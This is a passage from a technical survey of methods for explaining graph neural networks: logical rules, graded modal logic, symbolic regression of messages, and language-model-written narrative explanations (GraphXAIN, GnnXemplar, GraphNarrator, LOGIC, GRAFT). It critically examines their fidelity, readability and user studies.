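Grounding is easier in a knowledge graph because the nodes and relations already have names. A rule can use those names directly, as in "a molecule that has at least two nitrogen atoms or contains a nitro group". *EDGE* (Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) compared rules of this kind with subgraph explanations on three knowledge graphs, which describe a research institute and its staff (AIFB), molecules (MUTAG) and rock units in Great Britain (BGS).

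Two programs, CELOE and EvoLearner, learned a rule from examples that the GNN had classified as positive or negative, while PGExplainer and SubgraphX produced subgraphs. The table shows how accurately each explanation reproduced the GNN's predictions, with precision and recall in brackets. Precision is how often the GNN also predicted "positive" when the explanation led to that prediction, and recall is the share of the GNN's positive predictions that the explanation recovered.

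| | AIFB | MUTAG | BGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELOE (rule) | 0.74 (0.68, 0.74) | 0.68 (0.69, 0.95) | 0.49 (0.40, 0.93) |
| EvoLearner (rule) | 0.67 (0.57, 0.97) | 0.69 (0.70, 0.96) | 0.54 (0.44, 0.95) |
| PGExplainer (subgraph) | 0.90 (0.85, 0.95) | 0.76 (0.81, 0.83) | 0.70 (0.59, 0.57) |
| SubgraphX (subgraph) | 0.84 (0.80, 0.88) | 0.74 (0.81, 0.80) | 0.70 (0.56, 0.63) |

The subgraphs were more accurate on all three graphs and had higher precision, but the rules had much higher recall on MUTAG and BGS. Sapkota and colleagues attribute the higher recall to logic's greater expressive power, since a rule with "or" can cover many different cases while a single subgraph covers few.

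Another explanation is that the rules were too broad. The BGS figures imply that the GNN classified only about 35% of the rock units as positive, so always answering "negative" would have matched it in about 65% of cases, compared with 49% and 54% for the rules. On MUTAG, about two thirds of the GNN's predictions were positive. Always answering "positive" would have come close to the rules' accuracy and had perfect recall, so high recall there is not much of an achievement.

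The rules did predict the true labels on MUTAG better than the subgraphs, with accuracies of 0.68 and 0.72 against 0.60 and 0.58. That is useful to a chemist who wants to learn about mutagenicity, but it is weak evidence about the GNN. The rules also took between one and six minutes to compute, while PGExplainer took 12 hours on BGS.

The comparison is uneven because a single rule has to cover every node in the test set, while SubgraphX searches for a new subgraph for each node and can query the GNN as it searches. It would be surprising if one rule reproduced the GNN's predictions as well as explanations tailored to each prediction. However, a person can apply a rule to a new molecule without running anything, which a single subgraph does not allow.

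### Has anyone tested the formulas on people?

None of these papers reports an experiment in which people read a formula and used it. Azzolin and colleagues call their formulas human-interpretable because they match the planted rule or common knowledge, which tests plausibility. Armgaan and colleagues themselves inspected GraphTrail's formulas. Lu and colleagues and Sapkota and colleagues relied on automatic measures.

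Xuanyuan and colleagues come closest in principle, because they define a concept as interpretable if a person who knows only its description can accurately predict which nodes in any graph belong to it. This is a very good definition of simulatability for a single concept. But their "interpretability score" measures how well a description fits a neuron, and they assumed that people could apply the descriptions without testing this. "Has exactly one carbon neighbour" is surely easy to apply, but a long combination of such terms may not be.

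Geng and colleagues used coverage, stability and chemical validity to evaluate explanations instead of running a human study. They say that judging explanations in biochemistry takes experts, who are expensive and hard to recruit, and that lay people may find an explanation clear even when it is chemically wrong. Results would also vary with the participants and the study design.

These difficulties are real, but they don't justify leaving people out altogether. Musiał and colleagues found chemists to judge SEAL's explanations, and the DrugExplorer team recruited 12 medical experts. Lay people's opinions about chemistry are a poor guide, but a readability test doesn't have to ask for opinions. Researchers could give participants a formula with its drawings and a few new graphs, and ask which class the formula assigns to each graph. Every answer would be right or wrong, and BAMultiShapes and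 IMDB require no chemistry. Such a test would also show how long a formula can get before people start to make mistakes, which none of the measures in these papers can show.

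## Can logic or an equation state exactly what a graph network computes?

A formula extracted from a trained GNN usually gives the same answers as the GNN on most graphs, but not all. An exact formula would match the GNN on every node of every possible graph. Logicians have proved that such formulas exist for some kinds of GNN.

### Graded modal logic

Consider a social network in which each person has one job, and the sentence "at least two neighbours are chemists". To check it for one person, you only have to look at that person's neighbours. Graded modal logic consists of sentences like this, built from four ingredients:

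- a property of the node itself, such as "is a chemist"
- "not φ", where φ is any sentence already built
- "φ and ψ"
- "at least N neighbours satisfy φ", for a fixed whole number N

"At most seven neighbours", which described one neuron in the film networks, is the same as "not at least eight neighbours". Sentences can also nest, as in "at least three neighbours have at least two neighbours who are chemists". But graded modal logic cannot describe a triangle, such as a person with two neighbours who know each other.

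One round of message passing can evaluate the sentence about chemists. Give each person the number 1 if they are a chemist and 0 otherwise. Everyone adds up their neighbours' numbers to get a total, *m*, and then computes

new number = clip(m − 1)

where "clip" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The result is 0 for people with no chemist or one chemist among their neighbours, and 1 for people with two or more. For "at least N", the calculation is clip(m − N + 1). "Not a" is clip(1 − a), and "a and b" is clip(a + b − 1).

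*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn any sentence of graded modal logic into a GNN. Each node's vector has one number for every part of the sentence. The network evaluates the smallest parts first, and after enough rounds the last number shows whether the whole sentence is true of that node.

### The theorem and its restriction

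Barceló and colleagues also proved a converse for node properties definable in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "there is a node such that" and "for every node". A message-passing GNN can compute such a property exactly if and only if graded modal logic can express it. This limit holds whatever functions the network uses to combine messages.

The theorem covers only first-order properties, but GNNs can also compute properties that are not first-order. For example, a network can check whether a person has more chemists than physicists among their neighbours by computing clip(chemists − physicists). No first-order formula can express this for graphs of every size. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, gives the similar example of having twice as many neighbours with one label as with another. So the theorem does not imply that every trained GNN has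 an equivalent formula in graded modal logic. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) reports an exact match between fragments of first-order logic and networks that limit how far they count, but ordinary sums have no such limit.

The theorem also identifies simple properties that these GNNs cannot compute, such as being a red node in a graph that has a blue node somewhere. The blue node may be too far away for its message to reach the red one. Barceló and colleagues trained GNNs on this property, using graphs whose nodes form a line. Even with seven rounds, accuracy was only 89%, and always answering "no" would have scored about 80%. A GNN that also adds up the vectors of all the nodes, a step called a readout, scored 100% with a single round.

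Readouts make it harder to find a logic that exactly describes what a GNN can compute, and no exact description exists yet. Barceló and colleagues showed that GNNs with readouts can compute every property in a larger logic, C², which allows counting but only two variables. They left open whether C² covers all the first-order properties that such networks can compute. Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, proved that it does not, using specially designed functions. Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, showed that ordinary sums are enough to go beyond C².

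### Adding arithmetic to the logic

Nunn and Schwarzentruber (2023), in *A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks*, add arithmetic so that the logic can compare counts. In their logic, K#, the expression #φ is the number of neighbours that satisfy φ, and 1_φ is 1 if the node itself satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. Sentences can contain linear inequalities, so "more chemists than physicists" becomes

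#chemist − #physicist − 1 ≥ 0

They translate in both directions between K# and GNNs that add up messages, use the clip function and end with a linear classifier. To go from a network to a formula, suppose that the formulas φ₁ to φ_d describe the *d* numbers in a node's vector before a round. Afterwards, the formula for number *j* is

Σ Cᵢⱼ·1_φᵢ + Σ Aᵢⱼ·#φᵢ + bⱼ ≥ 1

where C holds the weights for the node's own numbers, A holds the weights for the neighbours' totals, and b is a constant. This is just the network's own arithmetic written as a statement.

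The proof treats every number in the network as either 0 or 1, which is correct if all the weights are whole numbers, but trained weights almost never are. Suppose a network first computes clip(0.5 × number of chemist neighbours) for everyone, then outputs "yes" for a person if their neighbours' results add up to at least 1. Ann has two neighbours, each with one chemist neighbour. Both neighbours get 0.5, so the sum is 1 and the network outputs "yes" for Ann. But the formula "0.5·#chemist ≥ 1" is false for both neighbours, so the translated formula gives "no" for Ann.

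One way to fix this is to use a separate formula for each level a number can reach, such as "at least 0.01" and "at least 0.02". If the weights have two decimal places, each number needs up to 100 formulas after one round. After two rounds, the values come in steps of 0.0001, so each number can need 10,000 formulas.

### Checking an explanation on every possible graph

The translation makes it possible to check a proposed explanation exactly. If the explanation of a recommender is "has a musician friend", Nunn and Schwarzentruber's method can answer four questions:

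- Does the GNN recommend exactly the people who have a musician friend?
- Does everyone it recommends have one?
- Does it recommend everyone who has one?
- Can it ever recommend someone who has one?

Each question reduces to whether any graph could make a certain formula true, and Nunn and Schwarzentruber prove that an algorithm can always answer this. They suggest using the algorithm to check candidate formulas from methods such as GLGExplainer. This would be a much stronger test than fidelity, which is measured only on the graphs in a test set.

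The difficulty is the running time. If a formula counts *n* different things at one level, the algorithm considers all 2ⁿ combinations of them that a neighbour could satisfy. With 32 counts, that is about 4.3 billion combinations, and the algorithm repeats this at every level of nesting. The formal bound is exponential time, even with a solver that answers certain hard problems in one step.

If no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, as in molecules, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. The memory needed is then manageable, but no known method is fast in the worst case. The problem may be much easier for particular networks, but Nunn and Schwarzentruber had not built a tool to test this.

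### Is an exact formula readable?

Even with whole-number weights, an exact formula for a network of ordinary size is far too long to read. For a GNN with three rounds and 32 numbers per node, the translation produces 3 × 32 = 96 formulas, each with up to 64 terms (32 for the node itself and 32 for its neighbours), or about 6,000 terms. Even this length is possible only because later formulas refer back to earlier ones. Written out in full, a single formula from the last round could mention the original node properties 64³ = 262,144 times. Using 64 numbers per node would multiply this by eight, and adding a fourth round instead would multiply it by 64.

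Replacing the arithmetic with plain "and", "or" and "not" can make a formula longer and harder to read. If nobody has more than 20 neighbours, "more chemists than physicists" becomes a list of ten alternatives: at least one chemist and no physicists, or at least two chemists and at most one physicist, and so on. A formula that requires at least 16 of 32 conditions to hold becomes a list of 601,080,390 alternatives.

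Nested conditions are hard to follow even in a short sentence. For example, the rule "At least two neighbours have at most one neighbour who has at least three chemist neighbours" mentions only one property, but few people could apply it to a drawing of a graph without making notes.

These formulas are perfectly grounded, because every symbol can be traced back to node properties such as "is a chemist", but that doesn't make the 57th of 96 formulas meaningful to anyone. People need a short formula that is equivalent to the network, and one may not exist. Nunn and Schwarzentruber call finding an equivalent formula their holy grail and leave it to future work.

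### Building a symbolic model instead

Another option is to skip the network and learn rules directly from the data. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, do this with SymGraph, which comes from the same group as LogicXGNN. It works like this:

1. Like LogicXGNN, SymGraph gives each node a code for the shape of its neighbourhood, up to one or two steps away.
2. It groups the positions in the neighbourhood that are interchangeable by symmetry, and summarises the features in each group.
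3. For each shape, a decision tree sorts the neighbourhoods by these features. A shape together with one of the tree's end points, or leaves, is a local predicate.
4. SymGraph counts how many nodes in the graph match each predicate.
5. A second decision tree predicts the class from the counts. Its rules have forms like "at least two matches for p5 and none for p9".

An evolutionary search decides how finely to divide each shape into predicates. It rewards accuracy and penalises a large vocabulary.

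One predicate for BBBP requires an oxygen atom at the centre and at least two carbon–carbon bonds among four surrounding bonds. A chemist can translate this into SMARTS, the standard notation for searching molecules for patterns. SymGraph can also distinguish a triangle from a ring of six nodes, because it uses the links between a node's neighbours.

Each count is the number of matching nodes rather than whole patterns. If every atom in a benzene ring matches a predicate, one ring gives a count of six.

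The rules are the model, so they cannot misdescribe it, but making them readable lowers its accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on test data. PROTEINS is a set of protein structures.

| Model | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | BBBP | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four standard GNNs | 83.0 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| SymGraph, decision tree | 81.4 | 76.8 | 87.1 | 72.9 |
| The same without counts | 80.1 | 74.2 | 84.6 | 66.7 |
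| SymGraph, random forest | 84.8 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 78.9 |

The decision tree scored one to four points lower than the GNNs on the three sets of molecules and nearly six points lower on the smaller MUTAG dataset, but it did better than them on the film networks. The third row shows that counting helped on every dataset.

Geng and colleagues emphasise that SymGraph beats a standard GNN, but on molecules this is true mainly when it uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They call this version a "gray-box" and suggest interpreting it by ranking its most important predicates. Such a ranking does not show how the predicates combine, which is the main advantage of a logical rule. The GNNs may also have been weaker than they could be, since they had only 32 numbers per node and their training stopped based on accuracy on the training data.

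Even the single tree can be long. During the search, the second tree could have up to 48 leaves for Mutagenicity, and the tree for each shape could have up to 16. On BAMultiShapes, Geng and colleagues had to match predicates such as p288 and p1104 to "house" by hand. As with LogicXGNN, the complete rule appears only at a depth of ten.

### Reading messages as forces

In physics, a readable explanation is often an equation. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained GNNs on simulations of four or eight particles that attract or repel one another. Each node is a particle, every pair of particles shares an edge, and the network predicts each particle's acceleration. The structure resembles Newtonian mechanics, with messages in the role of forces. The network adds up the messages for each particle, just as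 forces are added to get the net force, and a second function turns the total into an acceleration.

Cranmer and colleagues then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Their software combined and mutated candidate formulas, and they chose the one that gave the largest drop in error for the complexity it added. They fitted the message function and the update function separately, which made the search far smaller. If each function has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together covers 10¹⁸ pairs, while searching separately covers two billion formulas.

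This works only if the messages are readable. For particles in two dimensions, the table shows how well a combination of the true force components fits the main numbers in the messages (1 is a perfect fit).

| Message | Springs | Inverse-square attraction | Electric charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 numbers (the bottleneck) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

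The bottleneck helps for a mathematical reason. Let f be the force from one neighbour, e the message from that neighbour, and g the function that turns the summed messages into the net force. (This ignores mass.) If the network is right when there is only one neighbour, then f = g(e). If it is also right for any number of neighbours, then

g(e₁) + g(e₂) + … = g(e₁ + e₂ + …)

so g has to be linear. When the message has as many numbers as the force, g can also be reversed, and each message must be a linear mixture of the force's components. For example, the network could encode the force (3, 4) as its sum and difference, (7, −1). When the message has 100 numbers, g cannot be reversed, because many different messages lead to the same force. The extra numbers can contain almost anything, as long as it has no effect on the result.

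For springs, the fitted formula for one number in the message simplifies, after rounding, to

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles, and r is the total distance. The result is zero when r is 1, which is correct because the springs in the simulation have a natural length of 1. The numbers 0.60 and 1.36 are just the mixture this network happened to learn. A reader has to know about the mixing to recognise the spring law.

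Making the messages readable hardly reduced accuracy. For electric charges, the prediction error was 49 for the unrestricted network, 50 with the bottleneck and 52 with the penalty, but only the bottleneck produced messages that could be read as forces. A network's accuracy therefore does not indicate whether its messages are readable.

### When the formula is better than the network

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known formula. They trained a GNN on 215,854 simulated clumps of dark matter, called halos, to predict how dense the matter around each one is compared with the average. The formula they extracted was

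density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

Here M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and the C's are fitted constants. Heavier and closer neighbours contribute more. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists designed by hand.

In a further test, they left the densest fifth of the halos out of the training data and extracted the formula again. It had the same form as before.

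| Average error | Training halos | Denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula is a better guide to dark matter than the GNN, because it works almost as well on the denser halos as on the others. But it is less good as an explanation of the GNN, which makes large errors on the denser halos that the formula does not reproduce. Someone using the formula to predict the network's output there would be wrong. Cranmer and colleagues had also refitted the constants to the simulation data rather than to the network's output, which is sensible for discovering a law but moves the formula further from the network.

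### Follow-up work in 2026

The original bottleneck required knowing how many dimensions the force has. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) remove this requirement by pruning the messages during training. Their method recovered the correct force law in all four test systems, including one of electric charges. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) still uses a fixed bottleneck, usually of one or two numbers, to search for the equations that govern physical fields.

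Most of these successes involve laws that were short to begin with. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) applied the idea to harder problems in chemistry and materials science. They replaced every learned function in a GNN with a formula, which gave one long expression for the whole network, and then shortened it until a person could read it. The table shows the typical error at each stage and the error of a formula fitted directly to summary features without a GNN.

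| Task | Long formula | Short formula | Fitted without a GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| How readily molecules dissolve in water (kcal/mol) | 1.16 (220 terms) | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| How strongly molecules bind to metal surfaces (eV) | 0.27 (801 terms) | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The long formulas' errors cover only test data, while the other errors also include training data, so shortening the formulas may lose more accuracy than it appears to. For metal surfaces, an even longer formula with 1,912 terms reduced the test error to 0.23. The short formulas were barely more accurate than the ones fitted without a GNN, so making the formulas readable lost most of the accuracy the GNN had added. Yao and colleagues suggest that people read the short formulas and leave the long ones to computer-assisted analysis.

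## Does putting the explanation into words help?

Many people would rather read a few sentences than a long formula or a drawing of numbered nodes. Language models can write such sentences, and since 2024 several teams have used them to explain GNNs. Their methods differ mainly in what information the language model receives and whether anything checks what it writes.

### Turning scores into a story

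*GraphXAIN* uses GPT-4o to turn GNNExplainer's output into a short narrative about one prediction. The language model receives the subgraph, the importance scores of its edges and features, the nodes' feature values and labels, and the GNN's prediction. The examples show at most seven features and usually seven nodes, again because of Miller's work on how many items people can hold in mind.

One test used a network of 400 NBA basketball players, linked by their Twitter connections. The GNN predicted whether a player earned more than the median salary. For player 57, it predicted a high salary, and GNNExplainer gave its highest scores to two playing positions, the number of games played, and the player's height.

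Mateusz Cedro and David Martens, who developed GraphXAIN, distinguish a description, which lists such facts, from a narrative, which connects them. They cite research on science communication suggesting that people without prior knowledge process stories faster and remember them better. In their view, a list leaves readers to work out the story themselves.

In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) develop the argument with ideas from linguistics and philosophy. They hold that an explanation should give the reasons why something behaves as it does, rather than just describe how it behaves. One of their rules is that a narrative should explicitly identify the causes and effects behind a prediction.

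This is a reasonable account of what readers want, but importance scores do not contain causes of that kind, so a language model that follows the rule has to get them from another source. The research they cite also found stories more persuasive, which helps readers only if the story is true.

### Reasons that the scores did not contain

The table compares the information about player 57 with what the narrative made of it.

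| Information given to the language model | Reason added in the narrative |
|---|---|
| The small forward position has a score of 0.60 | Small forwards are versatile and often earn more |
| Games played has a score of 0.56 | Playing often is a sign of competence and reliability |
| Height has a score of 0.53, and the player is close to the median | The player's height may make it easier to play several positions |
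| Three linked players have high salaries | Connections with well-paid players might raise the player's own status |

The language model, not GNNExplainer, supplied all the reasons in the right-hand column. GNNExplainer's feature scores run from 0 to 1 and show how much a feature mattered, but not whether it made a high salary more or less likely. The language model added reasons because *GraphXAIN* prompts it to suggest why each feature pushed the prediction in a certain direction, to "introduce external knowledge", and to tell an engaging story.

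The narrative does use cautious words such as "could" and "might". But the reasons change to suit the prediction. Player 379 is also a small forward, but the GNN predicted a low salary, and the narrative for this player describes the position as "less frequently associated with a high salary". A second narrative about the same player, based on a larger subgraph, calls it a common role among highly paid players. A GNN could treat the position differently for different players, but the narratives make general claims about basketball salaries, which can hardly all be right.

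The same thing happened with films. A GNN predicted ratings of 7.96 for *8½* and 7.92 for *Amélie*. In one narrative, low box-office revenue may go with high artistic value, while in the other, revenue is a sign of success that supports a high rating. Each explanation sounds sensible by itself, but if a language model can find a good reason for either outcome, its reasons are weak evidence about what the GNN did.

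The measures that Cedro and Martens propose for narrative quality would not catch this problem. One gives text a higher score for phrases such as "as a result" and "due to", whether or not the causal claim is correct. In their example about a loan applicant, the credit model "starts by looking at" the amount requested, and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment the other way. The underlying scores show how much each feature contributed, but not any order of events. Cedro and Martens tested the measures only on tables of data, not graphs. They do acknowledge that explanations written by language models are prone to hallucination, meaning invented content.

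### What practitioners thought of the stories

The *GraphXAIN* survey had 20 participants. Three quarters were academic machine-learning researchers and the rest were industry practitioners. Participants saw three explanations each for a basketball and a film prediction: GNNExplainer's output alone, a narrative alone, and the two together. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on eight scales. Bold scores are significantly higher than those for GNNExplainer alone, after correction for multiple comparisons.

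| Scale | GNNExplainer | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.3 | **4.3** | **4.4** |
| Increases trust | 3.3 | 3.8 | **4.2** |
| Gives insight | 3.9 | 4.2 | **4.4** |
| Satisfying | 3.0 | **3.8** | **4.0** |
| Gives confidence in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | **3.9** |
| Convincing | 3.2 | **3.8** | **4.1** |
| Suitable for telling others | 2.8 | **3.8** | **4.2** |
| Likely to use it | 3.2 | 3.6 | **4.0** |

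Nineteen of the 20 people called narratives a useful addition. Trust did not rise significantly with the narrative alone (p = 0.25), but it did when people could also see the subgraph and scores. They may have wanted something to check the narrative against. However, when compared directly, the narrative alone and the narrative with the subgraph and scores differed significantly only in suitability for telling others.

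The survey did not include the plain description, although the paper prints one for player 57, so it can't show whether people valued the story or would have been as happy with the same facts in ordinary sentences. This matters because a plain description avoids most of the invented reasons.

The ratings also can't show whether anyone understood the GNN, because the point about versatile small forwards could convince people even if the GNN had used the position differently. The paper recommends narratives for non-experts, but everyone in the survey worked in machine learning or data science.

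### GnnXemplar: choosing representative nodes

*GnnXemplar* uses a language model to write a rule for a whole class of nodes. Its developers, some of whom also worked on GraphTrail, based it on exemplar theory, the idea in psychology that people categorise new things by comparing them with typical examples they remember. The method looks for typical nodes, called exemplars, in the GNN's embedding:

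1. For each training node, find the five closest nodes that the GNN puts in the same class.
2. Turn these lists around. A node represents all the nodes that have it on their lists.
3. Choose the node that represents the most others.
4. Keep adding the node that represents the most nodes not yet covered, until the exemplars cover at least 95%.

Suppose node P represents nodes 1 to 6, Q represents nodes 3 to 7, and R represents nodes 7 to 9. GnnXemplar chooses P first. Q would then add only node 7, while R would add three nodes, so GnnXemplar chooses R next, even though Q represents more nodes in total.

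Finding the best possible set of a given size is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is known for every case. Choosing greedily, as here, guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. For large graphs, GnnXemplar can estimate how many nodes each candidate represents from a random sample of size

z ≥ (2 + θ)·ln(2/δ) / θ²

where θ is the allowed error in the candidate's share of its class and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With both set to 0.05, about 3,025 nodes are enough, however large the graph is.

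### Writing code and correcting it

The language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then has to find out what separates an exemplar's group from other nodes:

1. It receives a sample of nodes inside and outside the group. Each comes with its features, the classes that the GNN predicts for nodes one or more steps away, and how far those nodes' features are from the exemplar's.
2. It writes a short Python function that returns 1 for members of the group and 0 for other nodes.
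3. The software runs the function and lists the nodes it gets wrong.
4. The language model suggests the most important change, then writes a new version.
5. The loop ends when accuracy reaches 95%, or after five rounds.
6. The language model translates the code into a rule in words.

The rule for a class joins the rules for its exemplars with "or".

Running the code is an advantage over GraphXAIN, because language models can give bad advice. In one example from *GnnXemplar*, the first function accepted no outsiders but recognised only 46% of the group's members, so it was clearly too strict. The language model's feedback was nevertheless that one threshold was "too lenient" and should be raised from 0.5 to 0.7, which could only make the function miss more members. The next run would expose a mistake like this, whereas GraphXAIN does not check whether small forwards really earn more.

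The table shows how well the finished rules matched the GNN on test nodes. Precision and recall are again measured against the GNN's predictions.

| Dataset | Fidelity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ogbn-arxiv (papers) | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Amazon-ratings (products) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
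| Questions (users of a question site) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Minesweeper (artificial grid) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| BA-Shapes (artificial network) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best competing method scored 0.56, and GLGExplainer produced a formula on only two of the datasets. But the competing methods were designed to classify whole graphs, so they are weak baselines.

A useless rule would score roughly 0.5 on fidelity, so these scores are also less impressive than they look. One competing method accepted every node on CiteSeer and Minesweeper and scored exactly 0.50. On WikiCS, GnnXemplar's rules missed 42% of the nodes that the GNN put in a class. Someone who relied on these rules would seldom be wrong about a node they accepted, but often wrong about one they rejected.

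### Does the sentence match the code?

The fidelity scores measure the code, not the sentence that people read. The sentence for the Cora topic "rule learning" assigns a paper to the topic if the paper mentions "inductive logic programming", "meta-knowledge" or "hypothesis space", or if "a large majority" of the papers one and two steps away belong to the topic.

The code is broader because it also accepts the phrase "logic program", and its test is met if more than 70% of the direct neighbours and more than 50% of those two steps away belong to the topic. A person applying the sentences would therefore classify some papers differently from the code. To find out how often, researchers would have to ask people to apply the sentences.

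The neighbours' topics in these rules are also the GNN's predictions, so a reader applying a rule to a new paper needs to know the GNN's predictions for its neighbours. The sentence does not make this clear, and many readers would assume it means the papers' actual topics.

Putting a rule into words does not guarantee that readers can recognize what it refers to, either. The rule for inactive users of the question site requires a feature profile "closely matching the exemplar node 11757". Most of those features are averages of word vectors, so nobody could tell whether a user matches by reading their profile. "Node 11757" is no easier to interpret than "concept 3" in a formula.

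### A rule that exposed a mistake

The other half of the same rule was very useful. It requires at least half of an inactive user's neighbours to be inactive, but in the real data inactive users are connected mainly to active ones. The rule therefore looked wrong even though its fidelity was high.

*GnnXemplar* shows the neighbourhoods of some inactive users twice, with the true labels and with the GNN's predictions. The GNN had labelled many of the active neighbours inactive too. The rule described the GNN accurately, but the GNN had learned the wrong pattern. Its overall accuracy of 97% had hidden this because most users are active. Only 68% of the users it predicted to be inactive actually were.

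The developers blame the imbalance between the classes. Because most users are active and linked to one another, the GNN may have learned that neighbours generally share a label. Message passing could also contribute, since it tends to make linked nodes' vectors more similar. The rule gave the developers a specific discrepancy to investigate, whereas a GraphXAIN-style narrative might well have explained it away by suggesting that inactive people naturally know other inactive people.

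### What the preference survey measured

*GnnXemplar* surveyed 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering, including some graph researchers. Each person chose five times between a rule in words and a drawing of one or more subgraphs.

| Dataset | Preferred text | Preferred subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 43 | 17 |
| Questions | 41 | 19 |
| Questions, small and simple subgraph | 36 | 24 |
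| BA-Shapes | 42 | 18 |
| BA-Shapes | 38 | 22 |
| **Total** | **200** | **100** |

The overall preference for text is convincing even though five choices by the same person are not independent, because 45 of the 60 participants chose text more often than the subgraph. The developers included one small, simple subgraph to check that people did not choose text automatically. Text still got more votes than that subgraph, but the preference was not significant (p = 0.08). This fits the idea that drawings do better when they are easy to take in.

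A drawing can't show hundreds of word scores, so the developers removed all information about features from the texts to make the comparison fair. The survey therefore tested simplified texts about connections, not the rules with keywords that GnnXemplar normally produces.

However, the instructions may have biased people towards text. Before each choice, people were asked to consider whether the explanation would apply to all nodes in the class, "not just individual examples". A sentence about a whole class seems more general than a drawing of particular nodes.

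This survey, like the GraphXAIN one, measured what people liked. To test understanding, researchers could show people the node summary that the Python function takes as input and ask them what the GNN will predict.

### Does the language model know what the GNN used?

Two other methods are for graphs whose nodes contain text, such as abstracts or product descriptions. A language model can often write a plausible explanation from this text without any information about the GNN.

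*GraphNarrator*, originally called TAGExplainer, starts from an explainer that scores every node and word. It writes the graph out as a document with sections and subsections, puts each word's score after it in brackets, and asks a language model for an explanation. It then keeps the explanations that do well on three measures and trains the language model on them, over several rounds. One measure is

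log [P(important words | explanation) / P(important words)]

For the first measure, the software hides the important words in the text and a separate language model guesses them. If an explanation raises their probability from 0.02 to 0.06, it scores log 3, or about 1.1. The second measure scores the change in the probability of the predicted class in the same way, and the third gives shorter explanations higher scores. An explanation can do very well on the second measure simply by naming the class, and the one that GraphNarrator prints for Cora names it in the first sentence.

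The developers also tried leaving out the importance scores, which show what the GNN relied on. By two measures, the language model did almost as well without them. On Cora, a language model could still infer the prediction from the explanation with an accuracy of 0.97, and the score for the most important words fell only from 0.418 to 0.402.

Three people with some knowledge of computational linguistics rated 50 explanations per method on each of three datasets, using a scale from 1 to 7. They rated GraphNarrator's explanations slightly easier to understand than GPT-4o's, by 0.1 to 0.3 points, and clearly better at conveying the structure of the graph. For insight into the decision on Cora, a simpler method called SMV scored 5.2 and GraphNarrator 4.6. The raters could not know how the GNN had reached its decision, so their ratings of insight can only be impressions. They did not compare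 any of the texts with a drawn subgraph.

*From Nodes to Narratives* introduces LOGIC, since renamed GSPELL, and makes a strong argument against explaining a GNN from its inputs and predictions alone. Suppose two models make the same predictions for different reasons. A language model that sees only the inputs and predictions would write the same explanation for both, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

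LOGIC gives the language model the GNN's own node vectors, converted into a form it can process alongside words. The language model then labels each neighbour as supporting the prediction or not, with a sentence of justification. The neighbours labelled as supporting form the explanation. To limit hallucination, LOGIC shows the language model only a few nodes at a time and deletes any nonexistent nodes from its output.

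This does not ensure that the judgements are correct. Removing the neighbours that the language model marked as supporting the prediction should lower the GNN's accuracy more than removing those it marked as opposing it. On Cora, however, removing the supporting neighbours lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and removing the opposing ones lowered it by 7.8. The results were also reversed on WikiCS, by a smaller margin, but were as expected on Amazon products. The comparison is rough because the two groups may differ in size. The developers warn that the explanations may not reflect the GNN's real reasons and could lead people to trust them too much.

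LOGIC's raters used the same eight scales as GraphXAIN's survey. They gave LOGIC 3.2 for understandability on Cora, compared with 2.9 for GNNExplainer, and 3.25 on Amazon products, compared with 3.33. Trust was also higher on Cora and lower on Amazon. These differences are small, and with only ten tasks they could easily be due to chance. LOGIC's text is mostly a list of verdicts about neighbours rather than a story, which may be one reason it did not match GraphXAIN's full-point gain. Another possible reason is that different people rated the two methods.

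### GRAFT: high ratings for rules about unnamed features

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) explains a class by its most important features. The method chooses ten varied nodes from the class, scores their features with Integrated Gradients, and averages the absolute values of the scores. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then turns the top 15 features into a rule of two or three sentences and revises it once.

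Averaging only the sizes removes the signs, so a word that lowers the score for a class can rank as high as one that raises it. The language model may then present the word that lowers the score as typical of the class.

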